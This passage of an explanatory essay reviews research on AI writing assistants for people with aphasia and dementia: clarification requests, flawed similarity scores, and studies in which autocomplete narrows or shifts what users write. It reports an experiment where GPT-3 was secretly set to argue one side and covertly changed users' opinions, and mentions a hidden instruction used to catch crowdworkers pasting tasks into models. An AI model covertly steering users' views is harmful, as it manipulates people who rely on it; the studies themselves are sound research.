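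The better prediction model did well when the question left little doubt about how it would end. When a question about which award the composer Franz Waxman won broke off after "at the 23rd", the model correctly added "Academy Awards". But for "Who wrote", it offered *The Great Gatsby* when the correct ending was *Harry Potter*, and for "Who was the father of", it offered Sigmund Freud.

Addlesee and Eshghi then ran a similar test on sentences in general, using a collection of nearly 85,000. They converted each sentence into a diagram of its meaning and scored the overlap between the recovered diagram and the correct one from 0 to 100.

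| Method | Overlap | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sentence | 84.7 | – |
| Asking, with separate models for the fragment and the reply | 83.1 | 1.6 |
| Asking, with one model for both | 82.8 | 1.9 |
| Prediction | 78.6 | 6.1 |
| Asking, but attaching the reply in a fixed place | 78.5 | 6.2 |

In the last row, an assistant that asked for the missing words but had no record of where they belonged did no better than one that guessed, so asking is useful only if the system has kept track of the unfinished sentence.

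A six-point drop can understate the harm because the score covers the whole sentence, most of which the system had heard correctly. A single wrong word can reverse a message while leaving most of the sentence intact. Prediction was particularly poor at names and negation, and what the father's daughter most needs to know is whether the message is "I can come" or "I can't come."

### How people ask for an ending

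When an assistant asks for clarification, its question should also be sensible. Addlesee and Eshghi showed 250 of the interrupted questions to paid online workers and collected 3,000 clarification requests, 12 for each question. They first discarded 32.3% of the submissions because workers had used a language model to write them. They detected this by hiding an instruction on the page that people couldn't see but a model would follow if someone copied the text into it.

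The examples in the table are invented responses to "Who was the father of".

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | "Whose father are you asking about?" | 35.2% |
| Repeats the ending and adds a question word (sluice) | "The father of whom?" | 40.9% |
| Only repeats the ending (reprise) | "The father of?" | 3.8% |
| Other, mostly guesses (predictive) | "The father of Queen Elizabeth II?" | 20.1% |

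All except the full sentences are incremental clarification requests, and the predictive requests are also guesses. M phrased most of her contributions to Ed's word searches as guesses, while these workers mostly asked for the missing words. That makes sense, since M knew Ed well and the workers knew nothing about the person asking.

Language models could learn to write these requests from a few examples. The researchers checked how often a model's question word matched one that people had used for the same fragment. For example, "The population of where?" would count as a match, unlike "The population of when?"

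| Model | Fragment alone | With instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.7% | 98.4% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 2.6% | 91.6% |
| Vicuna v1.5, 13 billion parameters | 11.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The first column isn't a fair measure of ability, because nobody had told the models to ask for anything. The second shows that nine sample requests were enough for GPT-4 but not for the smaller Llama model. These models are all old now, and current ones should do the task easily.

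Addlesee and Eshghi also tested whether models could use the reply to a clarification request. They compared a model's answer to a complete question with its answer when the question was interrupted, the model asked for clarification and it then received the missing words. GPT-4's two answers were identical 49.6% of the time, compared with 22% for each of the other two models. Most of GPT-4's other pairs seem to have differed more in wording than in meaning, since a measure of similarity in meaning averaged 94.8 out of 100. But the researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, or how often GPT-4 would give the same answer to the same complete question twice.

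### What the experiment leaves out

The comparison favoured asking because the researchers cut each question just before the part that is hardest to guess, often with no earlier conversation to help. People also stop before easier words, and a current model that knew the daughter had invited her father to lunch would have much more context than T5 had. But even a better model couldn't know whose father someone meant from "Who was the father of" alone.

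More importantly, the experiments included no people with dementia, and the simulated user always supplied the missing words. Someone who stopped because they couldn't recall a name may be no more able to answer "The father of whom?" than the Finnish woman was to answer "Which month?" The 0.77-point loss is therefore the effect of asking users who can answer, and the loss would be larger for people who often can't.

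Addlesee and colleagues have since built clarification requests into a robot that talks with patients and their companions in a hospital memory clinic. The robot's language model first checks whether a turn is a complete sentence and, if it isn't, generates a short question. When a user says "Name a song by..." and stops, the robot can ask "By who?" If the user replies "Queen", it can answer "Bohemian Rhapsody".

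In the clinic, a silence may also mean that the patient has turned to someone else. In the thesis, 28% of interactions between people with dementia and a voice system also involved their partner. When Addlesee and colleagues gave a language model only the words, it correctly judged 53% of the time whether a speaker was addressing the robot. Telling it whether the person was looking at the robot raised its accuracy to 85%. A patient who stops and looks to her husband for a word may not want the robot to ask her anything.

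Patients and staff reported that the new robot was much better than the previous version, which had replied to every turn. But the researchers had also changed the language model and added the ability to follow group conversations, so these reports can't show how much the clarification requests helped.

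## How often does a model's guess match what the person meant?

An assistant that notices an unfinished sentence still needs a good guess at the ending, whether it asks "You don't have a lift?" or sends the message outright. M set a high standard, since Ed rejected only 3 of the 31 endings she supplied. Studies that count correct guesses found that between a quarter and a half were right, and those studies asked for only one word at a time. One test of a language model on ordinary talk by people with aphasia reports 80% accuracy, but that figure isn't the share of guesses that were right.

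### Filling in the wrong words

The 80% figure comes from *Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia* (Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2025). The study used 1,982 utterances by 180 people from AphasiaBank, a shared archive of recorded interviews in which speech therapists asked open questions about each person's stroke and recovery. Annotators had already marked the wrong words and, where they could, noted what the speaker meant.

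The researchers replaced each wrong word with a blank and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rebuild the sentence. The model received sample corrections for each type of error and the last six utterances of the interview. A program compared GPT-4o's sentence with a reference sentence containing the annotators' words. One speaker's utterance began "I read ____" and went on "and then I can make ____". GPT-4o filled the blanks with "books" and "notes", where the annotators had "paragraph" and "sentence".

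Filling in these blanks is in some ways easier than finishing "Sunday... I don't..." because the blanks mark exactly where the problems are and often have more words after them. People also typed the transcripts by hand, whereas an assistant would depend on speech recognition. The task is harder in another way, because the blank hides the wrong word, which can be a useful clue. For example, someone who says "boater" while describing breakfast probably wants "butter".

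### What "80% accuracy" measures

To score each sentence, the program turned it and the reference into two long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculated their cosine similarity:

*cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)*

To get A · B, multiply each number in one list by its partner in the other and add the results. |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. Two identical sentences score 1. The 80% is the average similarity across all utterances, so in principle every GPT-4o sentence could have contained a wrong word.

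Adikari and colleagues give some examples of what this score can hide.

| With blanks | GPT-4o's version | Reference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel ____ now | I feel fine now | I feel tired now | 0.89 |
| I don't feel ____ | I feel good | I don't feel good | 0.88 |
| He ____ the ball again | He hit the ball again | He kicked the ball again | 0.87 |
| I ____ go to ____ | I love to go to school | I want to go to school | 0.86 |
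| I'm ____ to eat | I'm ready to eat | I'm ready to eat | 0.92 |

Changing "kicked" to "hit" barely alters the meaning, yet it scores slightly lower than turning "I don't feel good" into its opposite. The second error is especially worrying because "don't" wasn't a blank; the speaker had said it correctly, and the model deleted it. The last row is also odd, since two identical sentences should score 1, not 0.92. The exact figures may therefore be unreliable, but Adikari and colleagues acknowledge that sentences with opposite meanings, such as "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry", can score as very similar.

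Two sentences with opposite meanings can still get a high similarity score. Suppose an embedding has only ten numbers, each either 1 or −1. Nine reflect the topic and wording, and the tenth shows whether the sentence is positive or negative. Two sentences that differ only in the tenth number have a similarity of (9 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and don't keep negation in just one of them, but a small word that reverses a sentence's meaning can still have little effect on the score.

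These systems also tend to rate opposites as similar because opposites appear in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". A program that learns word meanings from neighbouring words will place "hot" and "cold" close together. Newer embeddings still have this weakness, according to research cited in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026). Part of the problem is how researchers define similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

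The score can even move in the wrong direction. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". The pair scores 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raises the score to 0.98.

Much of the 80% probably comes from words the speakers had already supplied. Adikari and colleagues also tested a program that followed hand-written rules for articles, verb agreement and spelling. It had no real way to work out what someone meant, but GPT-4o beat it by only about 5 to 13 percentage points. This suggests that a system can score around 70% by correcting grammar and spelling without working out what the speaker meant.

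The 80% figure is also hard to compare with other research. Adikari and colleagues list it under "Accuracy" in a table with 66.8% and 91.6% from two earlier studies. The 66.8% is the share of missing words that a model found within five guesses, and the 91.6% comes from a test with 12 sentences, so it presumably means 11 out of 12.

### What two therapists thought

Because of these problems, Adikari and colleagues also asked two speech therapists to rate 40 of the rebuilt sentences from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

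| Quality | First therapist | Second therapist | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.38 | 4.36 | 0.31 |
| Grammar | 4.36 | 3.93 | 0.33 |
| Faithfulness to the meaning | 4.17 | 3.90 | 0.30 |

These are good marks, though both therapists gave their lowest average to faithfulness, which matters most here. The kappa values in the last column are less reassuring. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If they would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.3 means they agreed 58% of the time.

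The two therapists' average scores for correctness are almost identical, so the low kappa means they often disagreed about which sentences were good. Their ratings show that the output usually looked sensible to a professional, though they rated only 40 sentences. The ratings can't show how often the output matched what the speakers meant, because the therapists didn't ask them.

### Counting exact matches

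A stricter test is to count how often the model produces the right word. Salem, Gale and colleagues did this in *Automating Intended Target Identification for Paraphasias in Discourse* (2023), using recordings of 240 people with aphasia retelling the story of Cinderella. They blanked out 2,489 wrong words, one at a time, and had the language model BigBird fill each blank using the rest of the retelling.

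In *Intended Target Identification for Anomia Patients with Gradient-based Selective Augmentation*, Kim, Storaï and Hwang (2025) later used the same collection to test GPT-4 and their own system. Their system picked the answer from a fixed list of words.

| Model | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| BigBird, no extra training | 25.5% | 37.9% |
| BigBird, trained on retellings by people without aphasia | 35.0% | 51.1% |
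| BigBird, trained on retellings by both groups | 50.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 32.0% | 49.4% |
| Kim and colleagues' trained system | 43.0% | 65.0% |

The best model was right about half the time, even in very favourable conditions. Everybody was telling the same well-known story, and five words, including "prince" and "slipper", made up 29% of the answers. Salem and colleagues also corrected all the other mistakes in each retelling before asking for the missing word, an advantage no assistant would have in a real conversation.

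Some of the answers also appeared in the text, because about a quarter of the wrong words came from passages where the speaker went back and tried again, often leaving the right word next to the blank. When Kim and colleagues deleted those copies, their own system's accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, while GPT-4's fell only from 32% to 31%. That harder version is closer to the father's situation, because he never manages to say "lift". On that evidence, a first guess at a single missing word would be right about one time in three.

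More information from the speaker doesn't always help, either. Kim and colleagues studied descriptions that people without aphasia wrote of films whose titles they couldn't remember. Deleting one sentence about the film improved a search program's results about 40% of the time, presumably because some of the details were wrong or misleading. People with aphasia can mislead a model in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, someone trying to say "godmother" talks about a queen.

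Errors also compound when several words are missing. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each word right, and the chances are independent, it will get two words right 25% of the time and five words right about 3% of the time. One of the utterances Adikari and colleagues print has five blanks. The chances aren't actually independent, since a correct word can make the next one easier to guess, but a wrong word can lead to more wrong guesses in the rest of the sentence.

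These results are much better for an assistant that offers choices than for one that completes silently. BigBird's success rate rose from 51% with one guess to 70% with five, although the user would have to read the list and recognise the right word.

### The people who need most help get the worst guesses

Adikari and colleagues compared their similarity scores across five types of aphasia. The severity scores in the table run from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more severe aphasia.

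| Type | Typical speech | Average severity score | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduction | Fluent, but with trouble repeating words | 66.6 | 0.888 |
| Anomic | Fluent, but with trouble finding words | 87.6 | 0.860 |
| Broca's | Short, fragmented sentences | 61.6 | 0.819 |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, but often hard to make sense of | 54.3 | 0.816 |
| Global | Very little usable language | 24.5 | 0.747 |

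Adikari and colleagues seem too generous in saying that accuracy stayed high even in severe aphasia. It was 0.747 for those speakers, about the same as the simple rule-based program's accuracy across all speakers.

Models guess less accurately for people with more severe aphasia because they rely on the surrounding words, and these speakers produce fewer words and make more errors. Salem and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted exact matches. BigBird was right 55.6% of the time for people with milder aphasia and 46.3% for those with more severe aphasia. It was also right more often for fluent speakers (52.5%) than for non-fluent ones (45.0%).

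In Adikari and colleagues' data, aphasia severity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in similarity scores. People with conduction aphasia did best, even though their aphasia was more severe than the anomic group's. They made relatively few errors for which annotators couldn't work out the intended word. Someone who makes frequent mistakes can still be easy to understand if the mistakes are close to the intended words.

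Errors of sound were also associated with lower scores. Adikari and colleagues suggest that invented words such as "busher" are hard for a language model to interpret because they resemble no ordinary misspelling. But the examples in the paper have blanks where the errors were, so the model shouldn't have received those words. People who make many such errors may also say less that a model can use. A system that processed the sounds might do better. *Evaluating the utility of large language models* (Cong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes promising results from BORT, a 2023 model that uses pronunciation as well as spelling.

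### Completing fragmented sentences

The blanks in these studies show where a word belongs, but people with Broca's aphasia often leave out so many small words that a model has to rebuild the whole sentence. In *Generating Completions for Fragmented Broca's Aphasic Sentences Using Large Language Models*, van Vaals, Matusevych and Tsiwah (2024) trained four models to do this.

They had too little real speech to train on, so they made artificial examples by removing words from ordinary spoken sentences. Their rules dropped half the verbs, adjectives and adverbs and 70% of small words such as "the". For example, "That band had sung that very night" became "Band have very night." The models then learned to restore the originals. On new artificial sentences, their completions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.87 or 0.88, a figure with all the weaknesses of Adikari and colleagues'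 80%. One model completed "I will worry it" as "I will not worry about it".

The models did the same to real speech from AphasiaBank.

| What the person said | One model's completion |
|---|---|
| Because kid in here. | Because there is a kid in here. |
| I know say. | I know what to say. |
| Ah I have lost my. | Ah I have lost my mind. |
| And he is. | And he is not. |
| And peanut butter is. | And peanut butter is not. |
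| I do it. | I do not do it. |

The first two are plausible and useful. "Lost my mind" is a common phrase, but the speaker could equally have lost a shoe. The last three reverse the statement.

The training method probably encouraged the models to add "not". Its rules often removed "not" from the practice sentences, so the models learned to treat it as a word people leave out and to put it back. That might sometimes be correct, since a person who drops small words may also drop "not". But it's impossible to tell from "I do it" alone whether the person left out a word that reverses the meaning, so the safest response is to ask.

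van Vaals and colleagues give another fragment, "He book table", which could mean that he put the book on the table, took it off or wants the one that is there. A person in the room could look at the table. The models did better with longer fragments, which contain more clues, but again that favours people who can already say more.

These models were small and already old when the researchers used them. Their training was also far from ideal, since a classifier could tell the artificial sentences from real aphasic speech 83% of the time. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would have no more information about where the book was.

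Only a few people with aphasia have tried such systems. In *Generative AI Applied to AAC for Aphasia*, Bailey, Herget and colleagues (2024) describe Aphasia-GPT, a web app they built that takes the user's speech and offers a list of complete sentences. They tested it with three people who had moderate aphasia, recording how each communicated with and without it.

They concluded that the app might work best for people with non-fluent aphasia who make relatively few sound errors. Someone who can clearly say "Sunday, daughter, lunch" has already supplied the important words and mostly needs a sentence to put them in. BigBird's lower scores for non-fluent speakers don't really conflict with this, because BigBird had to find an important word that was missing. The app struggled with speech that was hard to make out, and its suggestions didn't suit a wide enough range of situations. The pilot had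 three users and no count of correct suggestions, so it can inform the design of such apps but doesn't provide a success rate.

### Tests with newer models

The newest model in any of these accuracy figures is GPT-4o, which is several generations behind the strongest models of late 2026. Recent research on language models and aphasia has mostly addressed other questions. Cong and colleagues used models to imitate and detect aphasic speech, and *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that disable parts of a model until its storytelling resembles Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Al-Tamimi and colleagues chose R-SPEAK's first model by having five team members vote on answers to 30 questions. The vote identified the best of a group of small models but didn't measure how often that model was right.

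Newer models should do better on all these tests. They ought to avoid avoidable errors such as deleting "don't", and they can use far more of the conversation than six utterances. It is uncertain how much better they would be at finding the intended word, partly because the context may not contain enough information to identify it. Salem and colleagues also tested BigBird on Cinderella stories told by people without aphasia, with some correctly spoken words blanked out. The fluent speech around the blanks helped, but after training on such stories, BigBird still found only 58% of the missing words on its first guess and 80% within five.

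### Nobody recorded the right answer

An important advantage of that last test is that the researchers knew the right word, because the speaker had said it. When a person with aphasia says the wrong word, the "right answer" is someone else's interpretation, so these studies mostly measure whether a model's guess matches a human guess.

Salem and colleagues are open about how uncertain those human guesses are. Three trained assistants watched the video of each retelling and wrote down what they thought the speaker meant. They could hear the wrong word, see gestures and use their knowledge of the story. A speech therapist then settled their disagreements.

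- They started with 3,119 wrong words.
- They could settle on an intended word for 2,489 of them, or 79.8%.
- For those 2,489, agreement averaged 76.8%.
- They agreed completely on 1,244, which is about 40% of the original total.

BigBird's 50.7% excludes the 630 words that nobody could work out. With those words included, the model matched a human answer for about 40% of the wrong words. It scored 63.7% on words the humans all agreed on and 37.6% on the rest.

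When a model and the annotators disagree, the annotators may be wrong. Suppose annotators find the intended word 80% of the time and a model matches them 50% of the time. At worst, the model repeats all of the annotators' mistakes and is right only 30% of the time. At best, it is right every time the annotators are wrong, which brings it to 70%. The published score doesn't show where in that range the model's true accuracy falls.

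The true match rate may be near the lower end of the range. When several words seemed possible, the therapist who decided the final answers sometimes chose the one that was more common in that context. Language models also favour common words. If a speaker meant something unusual, the annotators and the model could both choose the same ordinary word, and the guess would count as correct even though it wasn't what the speaker meant.

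The Cinderella story limits what people are likely to mean. Adikari and colleagues used open conversation, in which a man might be talking about a neighbour or a hospital ward that the annotators had never heard of. AphasiaBank has separate codes for wrong words and invented words with no known target. One of its examples is "I go wolf," where no reference sentence can supply the correct word because only the speaker knows it. Invented words with no known target were most common in global aphasia, so the scores are least trustworthy for the people who also get the worst guesses. A better test would start from a message that the researchers already know.

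### Why unusual messages are the hardest to guess

Even a perfect model of English would fail in a predictable way. Researchers measure how unexpected a word or sentence is by its *surprisal*:

*surprisal = −log₂ p*

The surprisal of an ending is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives to those words in that context. Suppose a model gives "think I can make it" a probability of 1/4 as the ending of "Sunday... I don't...", and "have a lift" a probability of 1/64. Their surprisals are 2 bits and 6 bits, respectively. Each extra bit means the ending is half as likely.

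An assistant that always offers its most likely ending would choose "think I can make it". If its probabilities are accurate, it will be right one time in four. But it will be wrong every time the father means that he has no lift, or anything else less likely, and its average success rate doesn't show that all its failures fall on those messages.

The messages a model is most likely to guess wrong are often the ones most worth sending, because they tell the listener something new. If his daughter already expects him to say that he can't make it, hearing it tells her little, but learning that he only needs a lift changes what she does next.

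Surprisal doesn't measure importance, though. If a nurse asks whether a patient is in pain and "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the answer carries only one bit, but it may matter more than anything else the patient says that day. An odd remark can have very high surprisal and no consequences. The argument is also much weaker for small completions, such as turning "Sun" into "Sunday", where little is in doubt.

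### How much can context help?

People who favour completion can fairly reply that p depends on what the model knows. If an assistant has read earlier messages showing that the father no longer drives and that the neighbour who usually brings him is away, the probability of "have a lift" could rise from 1/64 to 1/2, and its surprisal would fall from 6 bits to 1. M's knowledge of the garden likewise made "okra" more probable.

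The evidence supports, up to a point, the idea that a model guesses better when it has information about the conversation or topic. SpeakFaster did better when given the conversation, and BigBird's success rate doubled after training on Cinderella stories. Adikari and colleagues recommend giving a model the recent conversation to help with ambiguous fragments, but the 80% they report already includes that help.

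Probabilities have to add up to 1, so information that makes some endings more likely makes others less likely. After its training, BigBird correctly supplied the name "Cinderella" on its first guess 182 times, but it also supplied the name 125 times when the speaker meant something else.

Personal data could have the same effect. If the father has turned down his daughter's last five invitations, an assistant that has learned his habits will be more confident that "I don't" begins another refusal. It may well be right most Sundays, but if he decides to go one Sunday, it will still confidently predict a refusal.

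## Do offered words change what a person says?

A wrong guess does little harm if the user rejects it, but people also accept guesses that differ from what they meant. Suppose the father has typed "no lift" and the assistant offers "I've no lift on Sunday, could you fetch me?" He may have wanted to add "at noon", but he may send the message without it because adding it is too much work. He may have been about to ask whether the buses run on Sundays, and only thought of asking for a lift when he read the suggestion. Or he may come to believe he had meant to ask for a lift all along.

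If a user writing to his daughter accepts a phrase that is only close to what he meant, he knows what is missing and can tell her later. He may also welcome a new idea from the assistant, since people often get ideas from each other. But if he mistakes the assistant's words for his own, asking him whether the message was right won't reveal the change.

### A model trained on one man's messages

In *I, Robot?*, Tobias Weinberg, the AAC user who led the study of joke interfaces, looks for such changes in his own conversations. He usually talks by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. For seven months he saved all 19,764 messages he typed in face-to-face conversation. He and his colleagues used the messages to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to continue his sentences the way he would.

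Even before the model had suggested anything, saving the messages changed what he said. Within two weeks he was swearing less and avoiding dark jokes, partly because he didn't want the model to learn them. When he wanted to complain about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app. An automatic filter then removed another 269 messages as offensive, so the training data was politer than he normally was.

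He used the model from June to August 2025. Each time he pressed the space bar after a word, it could propose the rest of the sentence. He could accept the whole suggestion, accept it up to a word he chose, or ignore it. He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, about one in 43. He most often took a single word, but the average was 7.5 words and the maximum was 55.

His average speed was a third higher with suggestions, at 41.7 words a minute compared with 31.4 without, but his typical message may have been no faster. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the speeds varied, was 70.8 with suggestions and 28.1 without. Since typing speed can't fall below zero, a standard deviation that much larger than the average means that a few extremely fast messages pulled the average up.

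The suggestions were much more useful in some situations than others. During a visit to a technology company's research lab, he accepted suggestions in full nine times, which added 74 words. While helping a friend fix some code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two, which added five words. When he was at an airport and late for a flight, he refused all 130 suggestions that appeared as he typed 134 words.

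He clearly didn't accept everything the model offered, but its suggestions sometimes changed what he said. When he was describing a study of a person with cerebral palsy, the model suggested adding "and later analyzed the themes in the responses." The phrase was accurate and helpful, so he accepted it "despite not being something that I initially intended to say".

That idea was new and harmless, and he knew it wasn't his. But on other days he noticed the model steering him towards familiar patterns and subjects he hadn't planned to raise. Once, on the subway, someone he had just met asked about his research. He waited to answer until the phone got a signal at the next station, because he knew the model was good at explaining his work and had decided to use its explanation before seeing it.

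### What 114 full acceptances can show

In 114 of the 153 messages, Weinberg accepted every word of the suggestions he used. *I, Robot?* treats this as a sign that the model's output closely matched his intent, but the figure can't establish that.

The calculation leaves out the suggestions he refused. Nearly every word he typed prompted a suggestion, so he and his colleagues didn't keep a full count. His messages averaged 8.5 words during the first seven months. If that average held, he wrote about 56,000 words while using the model and may have seen tens of thousands of suggestions. The 114 covers only what he did once he had found a suggestion worth using. If he accepted both useful suggestions in the coding session in full, that session would score 100%, even though he rejected 738 others.

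He also couldn't accept only part of a one-word suggestion, so every one he used would count as a full acceptance. One-word suggestions can't explain all 114 full acceptances, though, because those averaged 6.9 words.

More importantly, Weinberg might have accepted a sentence in full because it was exactly what he meant, because it was close enough, or because he liked an idea he hadn't had before. If he took the whole sentence about analysing themes, it is one of the 114, whatever his reason. To find out how often the model predicted what he meant to say, he would have had to record it before he saw the suggestion.

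### Predictive text and missing details

Weinberg also types unusually fast for an AAC user, so he has less reason than most to accept a suggestion that is only close to what he means. Adding " at noon" takes eight keypresses, or two seconds for someone who types four characters a second. One of the men who tested SpeakFaster needed roughly four seconds for each key, so the same addition would take him about 32 seconds, and he would have a much better reason to leave "at noon" out.

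Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, measured what people leave out when a keyboard suggests words. They asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs each, on their own phones. For four photographs the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for four it showed them only when the prediction model was fairly confident, and for four it showed none. The researchers asked for specific and accurate captions and promised a bonus for the best.

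They counted a word as predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions, to compare the wording fairly.

| Suggestions | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 |
| Shown when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 |
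| Always shown | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 |

With suggestions always on, people used 1.14 fewer unpredictable words per caption, a drop of about 17%. The 95% confidence interval was 0.68 to 1.60 words, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that offered words could change what a person writes in two ways. A writer might accept an offered word in place of a more exact one, such as "man" for "baseball player", or might skip a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" offered, tap it, and never mention the colour. In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered a word one position early like this at least once. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and nobody observed writers changing their minds.

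The suggested words seem to have influenced what people thought was worth saying. Saving effort can't fully explain the result, because people who had to type every letter would have saved the most effort by writing short captions, but they wrote the longest ones.

People still liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, detail and speed, they chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one with none 20 times. They also left fewer typing errors uncorrected when they had suggestions. Users can therefore be happy with an assistant that makes their messages less specific, so satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal the loss.

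The keyboard used a small language model that had no access to the photographs, and Arnold and colleagues caution against assuming that commercial keyboards have the same effect. A current model could often suggest "green", but it would still have to select which details to show, and the user might still leave out the rest.

### Suggestions that argue for one side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggestions can change a writer's beliefs as well as their words. The researchers asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without an assistant. The others had one running on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Its suggestions appeared about a second and a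 half after the writer paused.

Outside judges then labelled every sentence. Compared with people writing alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

To describe the size of the change, the researchers used Cohen's *d*:

*d = difference between the groups' averages ÷ standard deviation*

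Sentence scores ranged from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). The assistant moved the average by 0.29, half the standard deviation of 0.58 (*d* = 0.5). If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person with the favourable assistant would have written a more positive post than a randomly chosen person without one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

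Afterwards, participants answered a survey about their own opinions. Among those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effects on opinion were smaller, with *d* at 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. On the same bell-curve assumption, a *d* of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person who had used the favourable assistant would have a more favourable opinion than a randomly chosen person who had written alone about 56% of the time.

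Some people were probably saving effort. Those who finished in under 160 seconds showed a larger shift in their writing than average. But people who took four to six minutes also wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side, with a *d* of 0.34. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one, because people chose how long to spend and the slow writers may have differed in other ways.

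When the assistant argued against participants' views, only 30% of them noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and when it agreed with them, 10% did. Only about 20% to 34% thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, which is one weakness of their study. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others fixed this in a newer study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with two experiments and 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs.

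In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone, as if almost half the group had moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

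The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views moved towards the assistant's position, while those of the comparison group didn't. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards made a difference.

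Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggested words. These people chose to refuse, so they may have differed from the rest, but their shift shows that refusing a suggestion doesn't necessarily remove its influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had the assistant still called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

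Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify why people's opinions changed. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or work out what they think by looking at it. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. This explanation best fits people who accepted none of the suggestions. Nobody yet knows whether the change lasts for weeks, or whether using the same assistant for years would make it larger.

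### Would disabled users be affected more?

The participants in these experiments came from general online panels, not from groups of people with aphasia, dementia or severe fatigue. The exact effect sizes therefore don't apply to those groups, but some of the causes of the effects probably do.

People who type slowly probably feel more pressure to accept a suggestion that is close to what they meant but not quite right. Arnold and colleagues found that suggestions sped up slower typists the most, so these users have the most reason to rely on them. People who pause often would also see more suggestions from an assistant that offers one after every pause, as the GPT-3 assistant did.

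A suggestion may be especially hard to ignore when someone is searching for a word. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that a relevant word on the screen can outcompete the one the writer would have produced. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of assistants that suggest text at the cursor, found that people stopped drawing ideas from memory and began judging and developing the assistant's ideas. From these results, it is reasonable to predict that an offered alternative could make the intended word even harder to find for someone with anomia, but none of these studies tested this.

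Suggestions seem less likely to change the father's mind, because he already knows whether he has a lift. He might be much easier to influence if he hadn't decided whether he wanted to go. Someone with dementia who has forgotten what they were saying could be even easier to influence.

The researchers also made their assistants argue for one side on purpose, which most companies presumably don't do, but an assistant can lean one way without anyone planning it. *Reactive Writers* cites evidence that models intended to be neutral still have political biases, and that suggestions can make people's writing more positive. Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, cite research by Abdulhai and others in which AI writing help moved the meaning of people's text towards more conventional positions. For AAC users, the everyday risk is probably a gradual drift towards cheerful,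 ordinary replies, such as "I'm doing well, thanks", which was offered to a user who had typed "OK".

There is less evidence that people mistake a model's words for their own. In the opinion experiments, people had to press a key to accept suggested words, so they almost certainly knew where the words came from, but most didn't notice the influence on their views. *I, Robot?* also cites a 2024 study by Draxler and others in which people often felt that AI-written text wasn't theirs, even when they named themselves as its author.

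When Weinberg was describing a pizza crust, the model suggested "doradito", Argentine slang for nicely browned. He says this is exactly what he would have said, although the word never appeared in the messages used to train it. He may well be right, since people rarely discuss pizza crust and the messages could lack a word he uses for it. But someone who had mistaken a suggested word for his own would say the same thing, so his certainty doesn't show whether he would have chosen the word himself.

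### Helpers who believed they weren't writing

Facilitated communication shows how badly people can misjudge where words come from. The teacher Rosemary Crossley developed it for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that limit speech. Helpers, called facilitators, supported the person's hand or arm at a keyboard and were trained not to influence what the person typed.

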